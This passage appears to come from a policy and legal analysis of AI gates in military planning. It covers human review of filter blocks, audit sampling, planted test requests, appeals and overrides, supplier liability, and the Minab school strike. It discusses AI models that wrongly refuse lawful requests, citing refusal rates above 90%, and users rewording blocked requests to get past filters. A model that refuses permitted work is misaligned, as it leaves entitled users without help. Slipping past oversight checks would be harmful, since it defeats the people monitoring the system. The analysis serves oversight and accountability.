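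Human reviewers may not have enough time to judge each target. Israel's Lavender system, which searches intelligence data for suspected militants, reportedly identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war in Gaza, and many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A reader on Schneier on Security quotes both figures from *Black Box Warfare*.

The Israeli military disputed this account in 2024. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that its own directives required analysts to examine each target independently. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence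 commanders had agreed to accept.

Public evidence does not show how long a typical review took. Little information about Israel's military AI is available, but RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* still finds reason for caution about its alleged capabilities and role. The military's reply mainly describes what analysts were supposed to do, while the reports describe what some operators did, so the 20-second reviews could have happened despite the directives. If they did, an operator probably could not have checked a person's identity against independent intelligence in that time. One person could review 37,000 targets in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about 3,083 hours at five minutes each.

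If Kahn and colleagues are right, giving operators more time might have made less difference than critics suppose. An operator who carefully applies a low threshold will still approve many doubtful targets, so the person to question is whoever set the threshold.

### How much work review creates

The hypothetical network in the discussion of error rates blocks 10,940 of its million requests. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 912 hours, or 114 eight-hour days. About 833 of those hours would go to lawful requests and 79 to prohibited ones. Six full-time reviewers could keep up if the million requests arrived over a month, but it would take 114 if they arrived in a day.

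An understaffed office would do better to improve the filter than to cut total review time to 61 hours by spending 20 seconds on each request. The better filter in the earlier example produces 1,949 blocks, which take 162 hours to review at five minutes each. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats capacity, including how often a system can intervene, as a basic requirement of control. On that view, a review office with too few people has partly lost control even if each reviewer is excellent.

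The mix of requests also makes it hard for reviewers to stay alert. Only 9% of the original filter's blocks are correct, so a reviewer who releases every request unread will be right 91% of the time. A supervisor could not detect this from the release rate, because a careful reviewer would release nearly as many. Planting some clearly prohibited requests in the queue would quickly show who is releasing requests without reading them.

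Targeting can create an even heavier workload because each check takes longer. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If a proper check took one hour, reviewing the AI system's targets would require at least seven people working eight-hour shifts every day.

### Checking what the gate lets through

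Those 912 hours of review would not protect the network from the 50 prohibited requests that the filter lets through, because those requests never enter the review queue. Somebody has to check permitted requests as well to find them.

Finding wrongly permitted requests through a purely random sample takes a lot of time. The filter permits 989,060 requests, and only about one in 19,800 of them is prohibited. Reviewing 1,000 at random would take 83 hours and have about a 5% chance of finding a prohibited one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read roughly 57,500 requests, which would take nearly 4,800 hours.

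Reviewers can find many more mistakes by looking where mistakes are likely. Suppose 40 of the 50 false permits are among the 2% of permitted requests that the filter came closest to blocking. A sample of 1,000 requests from that group would contain two false permits on average, with about an 87% chance of at least one. A small random sample is still worth keeping because it can reveal unexpected kinds of mistakes.

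Planted requests can also measure how much a filter misses. If the operator submits 200 prohibited requests as a test, a filter that catches 95% should miss about 10, and one that catches 80% should miss about 40. This would distinguish the better filter from the loosened one. But the planted requests have to resemble real ones, or the filter will look better than it is.

Sampling usually finds a false permit after the model has answered, when reviewers can still repair the gate but it is too late to withdraw the answer. For requests that help to choose targets, reviewers could examine the sample before the output reaches the planners. In version B, the useful sample would be locations that the no-strike check had cleared. An analyst who compared those locations with recent imagery might have found the clinic before the commander approved the strike.

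### Is human review worth the delay?

Critics of human review can argue that it slows decisions and adds mistakes without making anyone safer. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in Iraq. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Long reviews would give up some of that speed. Reviewers can also be wrong when the machine is right, as on the Vincennes. Jarmak warns that a reviewer who cannot see the evidence or stop the action makes a decision look legitimate without reducing its risk, and may later be blamed for it.

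The criticism is partly right for a filter, because a person who reviews only blocked requests can release them but cannot stop anything else. Each prohibited request the reviewer releases by mistake therefore adds a false permit. Review improves safety indirectly, by letting the operator keep a strict filter that users would otherwise want loosened.

The benefit of human review depends on how careful the reviewers are. In the earlier example, the loosened filter misses 200 prohibited requests and the original filter misses 50. Reviewers would have to release 150 of the 950 prohibited requests that the original filter caught, or about 16%, to let through as many as the loosened filter does. Careful reviewers should release far fewer, and they would also restore most of the 9,990 blocked lawful requests, whereas the loosened filter still blocks 999. But reviewers who released everything unread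 would let through all 950 prohibited requests, leaving the network less safe than it would be without review.

Some decisions, such as whether to fire at an incoming missile, leave no time for a five-minute review. The argument for skipping review is much weaker when planners have days to prepare a strike on a bridge.

Better design can reduce both the delay and the errors. Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's may not be enough, since Holbrook and colleagues had participants do this and most still changed their judgment when the robot disagreed. Reviewers also need evidence to check the output against. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective designs prompt people to verify an output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A link to the satellite image would probably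 help the commander more than the model's written explanation of its choice.

Labeling machine-made work may also help reviewers. Jarmak describes an experiment in which 28 software developers searched and verified more, and made better repairs, when they knew a machine had written the code. Knowing this also increased their mental workload, so a label on every item might lose its effect.

Other proposals reduce the number of decisions that need human review. Jarmak would give a system more autonomy for one class of action at a time, based on its record in that class, and would always require human approval for irreversible actions. Under this approach, a model that drafts travel orders might soon need little review for that task, but its record there would not reduce the review of its strike recommendations.

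Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest limiting AI-assisted strikes, either by presuming them illegal when expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold or by allowing them only against high-value targets. Either rule could leave reviewers with fewer cases and more time for each. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that the rule must not reward a defender for hiding its forces among civilians.

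Green would make the institution that wants the automation prove that its reviewers can do the job. Before relying on the filter in version A, the department could run a trial with planted requests, realistic queues and reviewers of the rank that would do the work. If the reviewers released more than about 16% of the prohibited requests, the department would know that it needed different reviewers, more time per request or a better filter.

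## Who answers when a gate blocks a lawful request?

In version A of the bridge case, a filter blocks a planner's lawful comparison of two strike options. Several people are each accountable for part of that block, but no published US rule requires any of them to explain it to the planner or to let the request through by a deadline. A lawsuit could at best result in a payment years later.

Suppose the block forces the staff to make the comparison by hand, which takes six hours. In that time, enemy vehicles cross the bridge and attack a friendly unit, wounding several soldiers.

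### Who controlled what

Jarmak's rule for software teams is to assign responsibility only where control exists. In version A, at least two companies and three levels of the military share control.

| Candidate | Controlled | Could foresee | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | What the filter blocks, and how strictly | That a filter built for the public would stop some lawful military requests | The department, under the contract |
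| Integrator | What the planner sees after a block, and where the request goes next | That any filter will sometimes return nothing | The department, and the supplier under their own agreement |
| Accepting official | Whether the system entered service, and on what conditions | The false-block rate on the department's own work, if anyone had tested it | Superiors, the inspector general and Congress |
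| Commander | Whether the staff had another way to do the work | That software fails at bad moments | The chain of command |
| Planner | The wording of the request, and whether to report the block | Very little | The commander |

On a classified network, the department may see the filter wrongly block requests but be unable to change it, leaving any fix to a supplier that never sees those requests. A supplier that has received no reports can fairly say it did not know about a particular kind of block, but it can hardly claim surprise that lawful requests get blocked, since FitzGerald and colleagues published refusal rates above 90% for some public models in March 2026.

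The integrator is the company that connects the model to the planning software, as Palantir did with Claude. It is responsible for giving the planner a clear message and a way to reach a person whenever the filter blocks a request, even if the block is correct. If the planner sees a blank screen, the integrator has done its job badly.

The official who accepted the system is probably the most accountable, because they could have tested the filter on real staff work and refused to field the system without an override. The official's best defence is that someone more senior set a deadline or limited the choice of models, in which case that person should share the blame.

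Commanders are responsible for their unit's readiness, whatever causes it to fall short, and a unit that can't compare two strike options without one company's software isn't ready. But commanders don't always choose how much they depend on a tool. If an army replaces a targeting cell of 2,000 people with 20 people and Maven, a corps commander can't bring back the lost staff when a filter blocks a lawful request. In that case, the people who cut the posts should answer for the lack of a fallback.

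The planner did nothing wrong by asking. Rewording the question might have worked, but someone reviewing the logs could mistake that for an attempt to evade the filter. Unless the rules say users may reword a blocked request, a cautious planner will give up, and nobody will learn that the block was a mistake.

### The counter-drone memo as a model

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September requires written reasons for denials and an owner, deadline and escalation path for each approval barrier. These requirements would help the planner if they applied to AI filters as well as to human officials. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bottlenecks the memo targets, such as slow radio-frequency authorisations and safety reviews.

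The memo followed a finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that "a large percentage of installations" had no operational approval to use counter-drone systems. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that officials within the same service also interpreted the approved policies differently. A spokesman for the counter-drone task force replied that some of the information was 18 months old.

Several other parts of the memo would suit a filter. For example, ExecutiveGov reports that when tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues. A filter's owner could likewise release one class of requests for three days while the supplier corrects the fault.

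Approvers must use clearances that another service or agency has already given. If the same rule applied to a filter, one reviewer's decision would help every planner who asks a similar question. But a careless release would also spread across the whole network, so a second reviewer should approve any release that others will rely on.

According to the Pentagon's announcement, as reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An update to the model or the filter would often be such a change, and earlier releases should lapse until someone rechecks them.

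Hegseth's corrected copy of 5 November made only small changes, judging by Vincent's account. It removed references to a deputy general counsel for certain acquisition programmes and that lawyer's role in coordinating fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. None of the reported changes affects the duty to explain a denial.

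Officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". If a filter's blocks were labeled the same way, even correct ones would count against whoever runs the filter.

### Notice, appeal and override

A planner who receives a blank reply doesn't know whether to appeal, rephrase or report a broken connection. A useful notice would identify the gate, the category of rule and the person to contact. Security staff may object that detailed reasons could help an insider get round the filter. To address this, the system could show the planner only the category and the reviewer the full rule.

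This works for runtime filters, which the integrator can program to announce a block, but less well for trained refusals, which planners may not recognise.

Reviewing only the blocks that users appeal would take less time than reviewing every block. If users appealed 30% of the 10,940 blocks on the hypothetical network, reviewers would spend about 274 hours on 3,282 requests at five minutes each, compared with 912 hours for the full set. But nobody would look at the other 70%, and a junior planner may be less inclined to appeal than a colonel. Reviewers could check a small sample of the blocks that nobody appealed to estimate how many false ones the appeals process was missing.

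The time limit for review might be ten minutes during an operation and a day for routine staff work, rather than the memo's 30 days. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request should go to a more senior person. If it were released automatically, a blocked request could go through without review.

An emergency override lets the commander release a blocked request at once and justify it afterwards. Many hospitals have a similar arrangement, known as "breaking the glass", for doctors who need a restricted patient record immediately. The override depends on a later check by somebody outside the commander's staff, or commanders will declare emergencies too often. It also needs limits. A commander in a hurry could reasonably use it to release a blocked comparison, but should not be able to use it to dismiss a match with the no-strike list.

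When a model is trained to refuse a request, an override cannot release the answer because the model never wrote one. The practical remedy is a second model. Jarmak advises putting the recovery path outside the failure domain, which here means a backup that is not behind the same supplier's filter, since that filter would probably block the planner again.

A second system also gives prohibited requests another chance. If two filters each catch 95% of prohibited requests, wrongly block 1% of lawful ones and make their errors independently, and every blocked user tries both, the figures for a million requests would change as follows:

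| Arrangement | Lawful requests blocked | Prohibited requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 9,990 | 50 |
| A second system for blocked requests | About 100 | About 98 |

With a second system, the department would accept one extra false permit for roughly every 208 false blocks it avoided, compared with one for every 60 from loosening the single filter in the earlier example. Real filters share many mistakes, so a second system would avoid fewer false blocks than this and also add fewer false permits. Even so, it looks like the better way to reduce false blocks where a second supplier is available.

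### When the gate itself breaks

Whether a broken filter should block every request (fail closed) or allow every request (fail open) depends on the harm each would cause. If the hypothetical network's million requests arrive evenly over 30 days, about 1,389 arrive each hour, of which one or two are prohibited. Failing closed for an hour would delay nearly 1,400 lawful requests. Failing closed therefore makes sense if letting one prohibited request through would do more harm than delaying about 1,000 lawful ones.

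A model that drafts travel orders should probably fail open, but a no-strike check should fail closed, with staff checking the target by hand, because missing one hospital would do far more harm than a faulty travel order.

The calculation assumes that people behave the same way when the gate is broken. Someone who knows when a filter has failed open can hold prohibited requests for that hour, and an enemy who can break a fail-closed filter can stop the staff's work. Sending every request to human reviewers would avoid both problems, but would take about 116 reviewers at five minutes per request. A duty officer could realistically handle only the urgent cases.

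Counter-drone work has caused both harms, through human decisions rather than broken software. Bases without approval could not use their defences against drones overhead. But in February 2026, US border personnel at Fort Bliss in Texas fired a Pentagon laser at what they took to be drug-cartel drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article. Nobody had coordinated the test with the Federal Aviation Administration, which temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that lawmakers criticised several agencies after two laser incidents that month led to airspace closures in Texas.

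### When an executive decides

The best-known cases of suppliers limiting military service involve executives' decisions more than automated errors. In 2022, Ukraine sent naval drones to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which did not cover Crimea. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused Ukraine's emergency request for coverage.

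Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off. Isaacson later corrected this, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed it was on. Musk said agreeing to turn it on would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

An automatic location limit disconnected the drones from Starlink, and Musk then declined to override it. The request was lawful and authorised in the sense that enemy warships are lawful targets and Ukraine's authorities had approved the attack. But SpaceX had not promised to cover Crimea, and the Pentagon did not announce a contract for Starlink in Ukraine until 2023. Ukraine had little means of making Musk explain his decision.

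Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk also ordered Starlink shut off in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, that episode resembles the mid-operation shutdown the Pentagon feared from Anthropic more closely than the Crimea request does.

The restrictions of February 2026 were different because the customer helped design them. Russian forces had been fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones, so SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals and disconnected the rest. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, acknowledged problems for Ukrainian units that had not registered their privately bought terminals in time. The automated gate wrongly blocked those units, but they could find out why and apply to the ministry to fix it. The planner in version A would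 be much better off with a similar arrangement.

Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli unit after a company review, not through an automatic block. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that the review had relied on Microsoft's business records, not the customer's content.

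Microsoft's decision was a wrongful block only if the surveillance was lawful and the contract allowed it. Microsoft said its terms of service did not allow it. People who think the surveillance was unlawful would call the decision correct but late.

At both companies, a named executive made the decision and defended it in public. Often no named person answers for a filter's threshold, and the planner cannot question an engineer who adjusted it months earlier. An executive's decision can do more damage, though, because it can remove a service from an entire force. The department's contracts therefore need to provide notice periods and a right to continued service for executives' decisions, and quick appeals for filter errors.

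### What US law offers afterwards

In version A, the department could bring a contract claim against the supplier, but the claim would probably be weak. A guarantee of uninterrupted service covers outages, but a filter that wrongly blocks one request is still running. The standard federal clause for commercial purchases lets the government require a supplier to redo defective work. But unless the supplier has given an express warranty, the clause rules out damages for the wider consequences of defects in accepted work. Agreements outside the standard rules can include stronger terms, such as a price cut when false blocks on an agreed set of requests exceed a limit.

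The wounded soldiers cannot sue the government, even if an official accepted the filter without testing it. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), the government keeps its immunity for injuries that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to" military service, as Sauer, Shumate and Sturgill restate the rule in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. Injuries from enemy fire during an operation clearly qualify. The Supreme Court declined to revisit the doctrine in November 2025, although Justice Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, called *Feres* "a difficult decision to justify".

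*Feres* does not protect private companies from service members' claims. Wright (2026), a retired Navy lawyer, writes in *When You Are Injured on Active Duty* that service members may be able to sue a federal contractor "under some conditions". The supplier would probably raise the government contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

In that case a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that state law required an escape hatch that opened inward. The federal contract required one that opened outward, so the manufacturer could not have satisfied both. A supplier must establish all three elements of the defence.

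| Element | A filter the supplier designed alone | A filter built to government instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The government approved precise specifications | Probably fails, because no specification covers what to block | Met if the instructions cover the kind of request at issue |
| The product conformed to them | Little or nothing to conform to | Met unless the filter blocks more than the instructions require |
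| The supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not | Met if it disclosed its false-block rates, but this cannot make up for the first element | Met on the same condition |

The Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) makes it unlikely that a supplier that designed its own filter could extend the defence to cover itself. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a contractor, Fluor, at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan built a bomb there and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and sued Fluor. The Army had found that Fluor supervised the man poorly. By six votes to three, the Court let the suit go ahead because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct that Hencely complained about.

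The majority noted that *Boyle* generally gives no protection for a stock model, or for a defect that the government's specifications don't address. In *Boyle*'s example, which the majority repeated, the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, so the manufacturer can still comply with a state's duty to include a safety feature. The version A filter resembles the air conditioner if the department ordered a planning assistant and left the supplier to decide what to block. The ChatGPT that OpenAI reportedly planned to supply to GenAI.mil, with the same guardrails as the civilian product, looks very much like a stock model.

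A supplier could argue that the department approved the filter's design by testing and accepting it, but would need evidence that officials examined what the filter blocks. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a government rubber stamp on a contractor's design was not approval.

A supplier that runs its filter in the cloud might instead argue that it provides a service, which *Boyle* does not directly cover. It would then rely on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which a contractor building dikes for the government washed away part of a family's land. That defence also covers only what the government asked the contractor to do, so it probably would not protect a supplier that designed the filter alone.

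Even if the supplier lost the defence, the soldiers would still have to prove under state law that the company owed them a duty, acted carelessly and caused their injuries. Causation would be the hardest to prove, because the supplier could blame the commander for having no fallback. A court in the bridge case could hardly avoid judging whether military decisions were reasonable, whereas the appeals court in Hencely's case thought it could resolve his claims without doing so.

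Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that negligence suits against military contractors would expose sensitive combat documents and subject military decisions to judicial scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). His warning applies more strongly to a suit over a filter used in targeting than to one over supervision of a base's vehicle yard. Franklin Rosenblatt, a retired Army lawyer quoted in Task & Purpose's *Military contractors no longer have ‘immunity’ to lawsuits brought by troops*, said *Hencely* could lead to a lot of litigation if some states make these claims easy to bring.

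Congress could change the rule, and the Congressional Research Service lists options that include general protection for contractors in combat activities and protection only for those who follow specific government commands. The narrower option would give a supplier a reason to ask for written instructions on what its filter should block, which would force the department to decide what it wants blocked.

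Current law already gives suppliers some reason to let the government control their filters. OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety stack would make the *Boyle* defence harder to establish, whereas Google's reported agreement to adjust filters at the government's request might make it easier. If the government specified the exact rule that blocked the planner, the wounded soldiers might be unable to sue either the government or the supplier, though they would still be eligible for military medical care and disability benefits.

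## Who answers when a gate permits a request that leads to unlawful harm?

When an automated gate clears an unlawful attack, the people who planned, approved and carried it out are still responsible, as is their state. The clearance is only evidence of what those people knew. It can decide a criminal case, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind, and a commander who sincerely trusted a wrong output may not have had one. The state's responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking, but victims have few ways to enforce it.

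### What the law requires and what software can check

The law of war imposes three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The duty of precautions covers the practical steps before and during an attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one.

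A no-strike check helps verify a target but is not enough on its own. If it finds no match, the site may be a military objective, or it may be a school that nobody has put on the list. The law requires evidence that the target is military, and a missing entry is very weak evidence of that.

| Duty | What a machine check can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Compare coordinates with protected sites, and flag old or conflicting records | Whether the evidence shows a military objective today |
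| Keep harm proportionate | Estimate how many civilians are within range of the blast | What the strike is worth, and whether the harm would be excessive |
| Choose the weapon and the time | Compare the likely damage from different weapons at different hours | Whether a safer option would still achieve the purpose |
| Cancel or suspend | Alert staff to new information | Whether the new information casts enough doubt on the target |

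Proportionality is the hardest duty to automate. A program might estimate that one bomb would kill 12 civilians and a smaller one four, but no formula converts a destroyed bridge into a number of lives. Destroying the bridge is worth far more if enemy reserves have to cross it tonight than if they crossed yesterday. Software is better at estimating casualties, but those estimates depend on correct locations. If the database places a clinic a kilometre from its true location, the program may estimate zero civilian deaths, and the commander will see no expected harm to weigh against the military advantage.

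### Four routes to accountability

Prosecutors would look first at the people who ordered or carried out the attack. Human Rights Watch describes war crimes as serious violations that individuals commit deliberately or recklessly. Obeying a manifestly unlawful order is no defence, but the crew that fires the missile is usually the least likely to be charged, because it seldom knows what is at the coordinates it receives from headquarters.

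Command responsibility can reach superiors who never ordered the crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor has to prove three main elements against a military commander:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
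- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation.

Customary law is somewhat kinder to commanders on the second element, because they must have had information that gave them reason to know.

The first element limits how far command responsibility applies to automated gates. Software cannot commit a crime, so if everyone in the chain honestly believed a wrong output, there may be no crime for a superior to answer for. A commander who personally approves the strike is directly liable for that decision anyway. The doctrine matters more for a general who knew that staff were recklessly approving targets from old records and let them continue, or who learned of a crime afterwards and did nothing.

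Military discipline has a lower threshold. US military law punishes dereliction of duty even when it was negligent, and superiors can reprimand officers or remove them from command without a trial. In 2015 a US aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members and prosecuted none, and the head of Central Command said that the term "war crime" typically applied to intentional acts. An automated gate might well have prevented the attack. Headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list and received the target's coordinates before the aircraft fired, but nobody noticed that they matched.

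The last route is to hold the state itself responsible. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces whether or not any soldier is guilty of a crime. Human Rights Watch notes that a government responsible for violations must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute. This route is well suited to errors spread across databases, software and several offices, because nobody has to prove what any particular officer believed.

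Victims may struggle to collect compensation. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that states keep their immunity in foreign courts for what their forces do in armed conflict. The United States does not accept that court's general jurisdiction, and the US statute that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat activities in wartime. In practice, foreign victims mostly depend on voluntary payments from the government that harmed them.

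### Honest mistake, negligence or recklessness?

Under the law, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. A US tribunal at Nuremberg applied this principle in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had laid waste to northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges thought he may well have been wrong about the military need, but they acquitted him of the charge over this destruction because he had honestly believed, from what he knew, that the need was urgent. They convicted him of other crimes.

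A false permit can put a commander in a similar position. Suppose the target record shows a recent review, the image looks right and the no-strike check finds no match. If the commander approves the strike and the site turns out to be a school, that is probably an honest mistake. If the record has no review date and the commander fails to ask for one as the procedure requires, that looks like negligence. Negligence can justify discipline but rarely supports a war-crimes conviction.

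Recklessness requires more, because the person must recognise a substantial risk and go ahead anyway. If the screen marks a building's target record as overdue for review, and the commander understands that civilians may now be using the building but approves the strike to save time, a prosecutor would have a serious case. A warning is weaker evidence that the commander recognised the risk if the system attaches it to half the target list, because the commander could plausibly have stopped taking it seriously. Automation bias similarly helps to explain why an officer believed the system's output, but it doesn't make the belief reasonable.

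Long target lists complicate the test. Even if 99.5% of the records in a database were correct, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five wrong ones, and any experienced commander knows that such a list must contain some errors. Knowing this is not the same as recognising a risk at a particular building, but it makes it much harder to defend skipping an easy check that would have found the errors.

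Criminal law also doesn't usually combine what different people knew. If an analyst knew that a building had become a school and a commander knew only that the records were old, neither had all the relevant information. The state has a weaker claim to ignorance because both worked for it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) puts the death toll at 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. This matches the figures of a United Nations fact-finding mission, which found that at least 178 civilians died in two strikes that day, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd. Iranian state media have reported 168 deaths, and Iranian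 authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. But ABC Color reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, linked the impact to a US attack in testimony to the House of Representatives in May. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so most of what is known about the targeting comes from anonymous officials who described the inquiry to journalists.

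#### What happened to the target data

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2013 showed a single site, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the compound and the school had its own entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

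A US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database that planners used to develop targets. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that the military reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database. The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the war began. Central Command officers then produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to the New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites.

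The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* recounts that the New York Times also found that targeting officials had relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is puzzling, because images of that age should have shown the painted walls and the football pitch if commercial satellites had already captured them in 2018. Either the imagery was older than reported or somebody misread it, and different people would be responsible for those two errors.

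#### Which checks failed

CNN reported in July that the military's systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. According to SAN, two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the story. The published accounts don't establish whether the school's own record carried a warning. If it did, few facts would matter more to a criminal case than who saw the warning and approved the target.

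Civilian-harm teams, another safeguard, were largely gone. These teams map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site, according to officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one before the military restored a handful of posts.

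US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each check took an hour, ten people would have needed about two and a half working weeks to review 1,000 targets. Jan Egeland, who heads the Norwegian Refugee Council, warns in his foreword to McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard's *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (2026) that AI systems can generate potential targets faster than people can accurately validate them.

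Lack of time is a weak excuse, because feasibility depends on the circumstances and the attackers chose when to start. Officials told Bloomberg that an order in late February for an extensive air assault had cut the time for finalising targets. A commander might reasonably rush a strike on a mobile missile launcher that could be gone within the hour, but a strike on a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade could have waited for a second look. "There's no fog of war on the first day," said Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who cited the strike in articles of impeachment against Hegseth in November.

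The duty to cancel an attack is a separate issue. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, concluded that news reports after the first missiles gave US forces a chance to reassess the site before later strikes that day. Investigators would have to find out whether anyone who could stop those strikes had seen the reports.

#### What AI did, as far as anyone has shown

Central Command used Maven, which combines more than 150 data sources. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven helped cut parts of the targeting work from hours to minutes, and that some staff expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. It did not in this case. The Pentagon inquiry reportedly lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

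That is evidence about how people used Maven, but it does not show that AI selected the school. Zee News found no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school. A site already listed in the database as a military facility could have reached the target list without any AI. Staff working by hand from the same record might have made the same mistake, although they would have made fewer such decisions in a day and had more time to notice it.

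Because Claude had been part of Maven, people also asked whether it had contributed to the strike. In June 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude was involved, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. His first statement is plausible, since Anthropic could not see the prompts. The second is consistent with the company's limit on weapons, which covered only lethal autonomous warfare, because human commanders approved these targets. A military user could therefore comply with a supplier's usage policy while preparing an unlawful attack.

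It remains unknown whether a language model processed the school's record and, if so, what it returned and whether anyone relied on the answer. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. According to a person familiar with the matter, the function has already found some anomalies. Better software might have caught the error at Minab, but only if it had access to the analyst's note or a recent image.

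#### Was it a war crime?

The UN mission, made up of independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes the mission's finding that the failure to update and verify the data "went beyond mere negligence", because US forces had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

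The mission also concluded that the school was the "intended point of impact". The mission based its finding about state of mind on recklessness, so this phrase probably means that the missiles hit the building planners had aimed at, even if the planners were wrong about what it was. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* instead presents the conclusion as a finding of intent to strike a civilian target.

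The evidence of recklessness is rather general. The mission relied on the outdated database and on public statements by President Trump and Hegseth dismissing rules that protect civilians. These statements may reveal the two men's attitude, but they don't establish what the officer who approved this target knew. The mission had little chance to find out because the United States did not answer its requests for information. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. CNN's account of the ignored warnings would strengthen the case considerably if its sources testified to it.

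The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the report is not legally binding, though its findings could eventually help bring cases in international courts. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a conviction requires.

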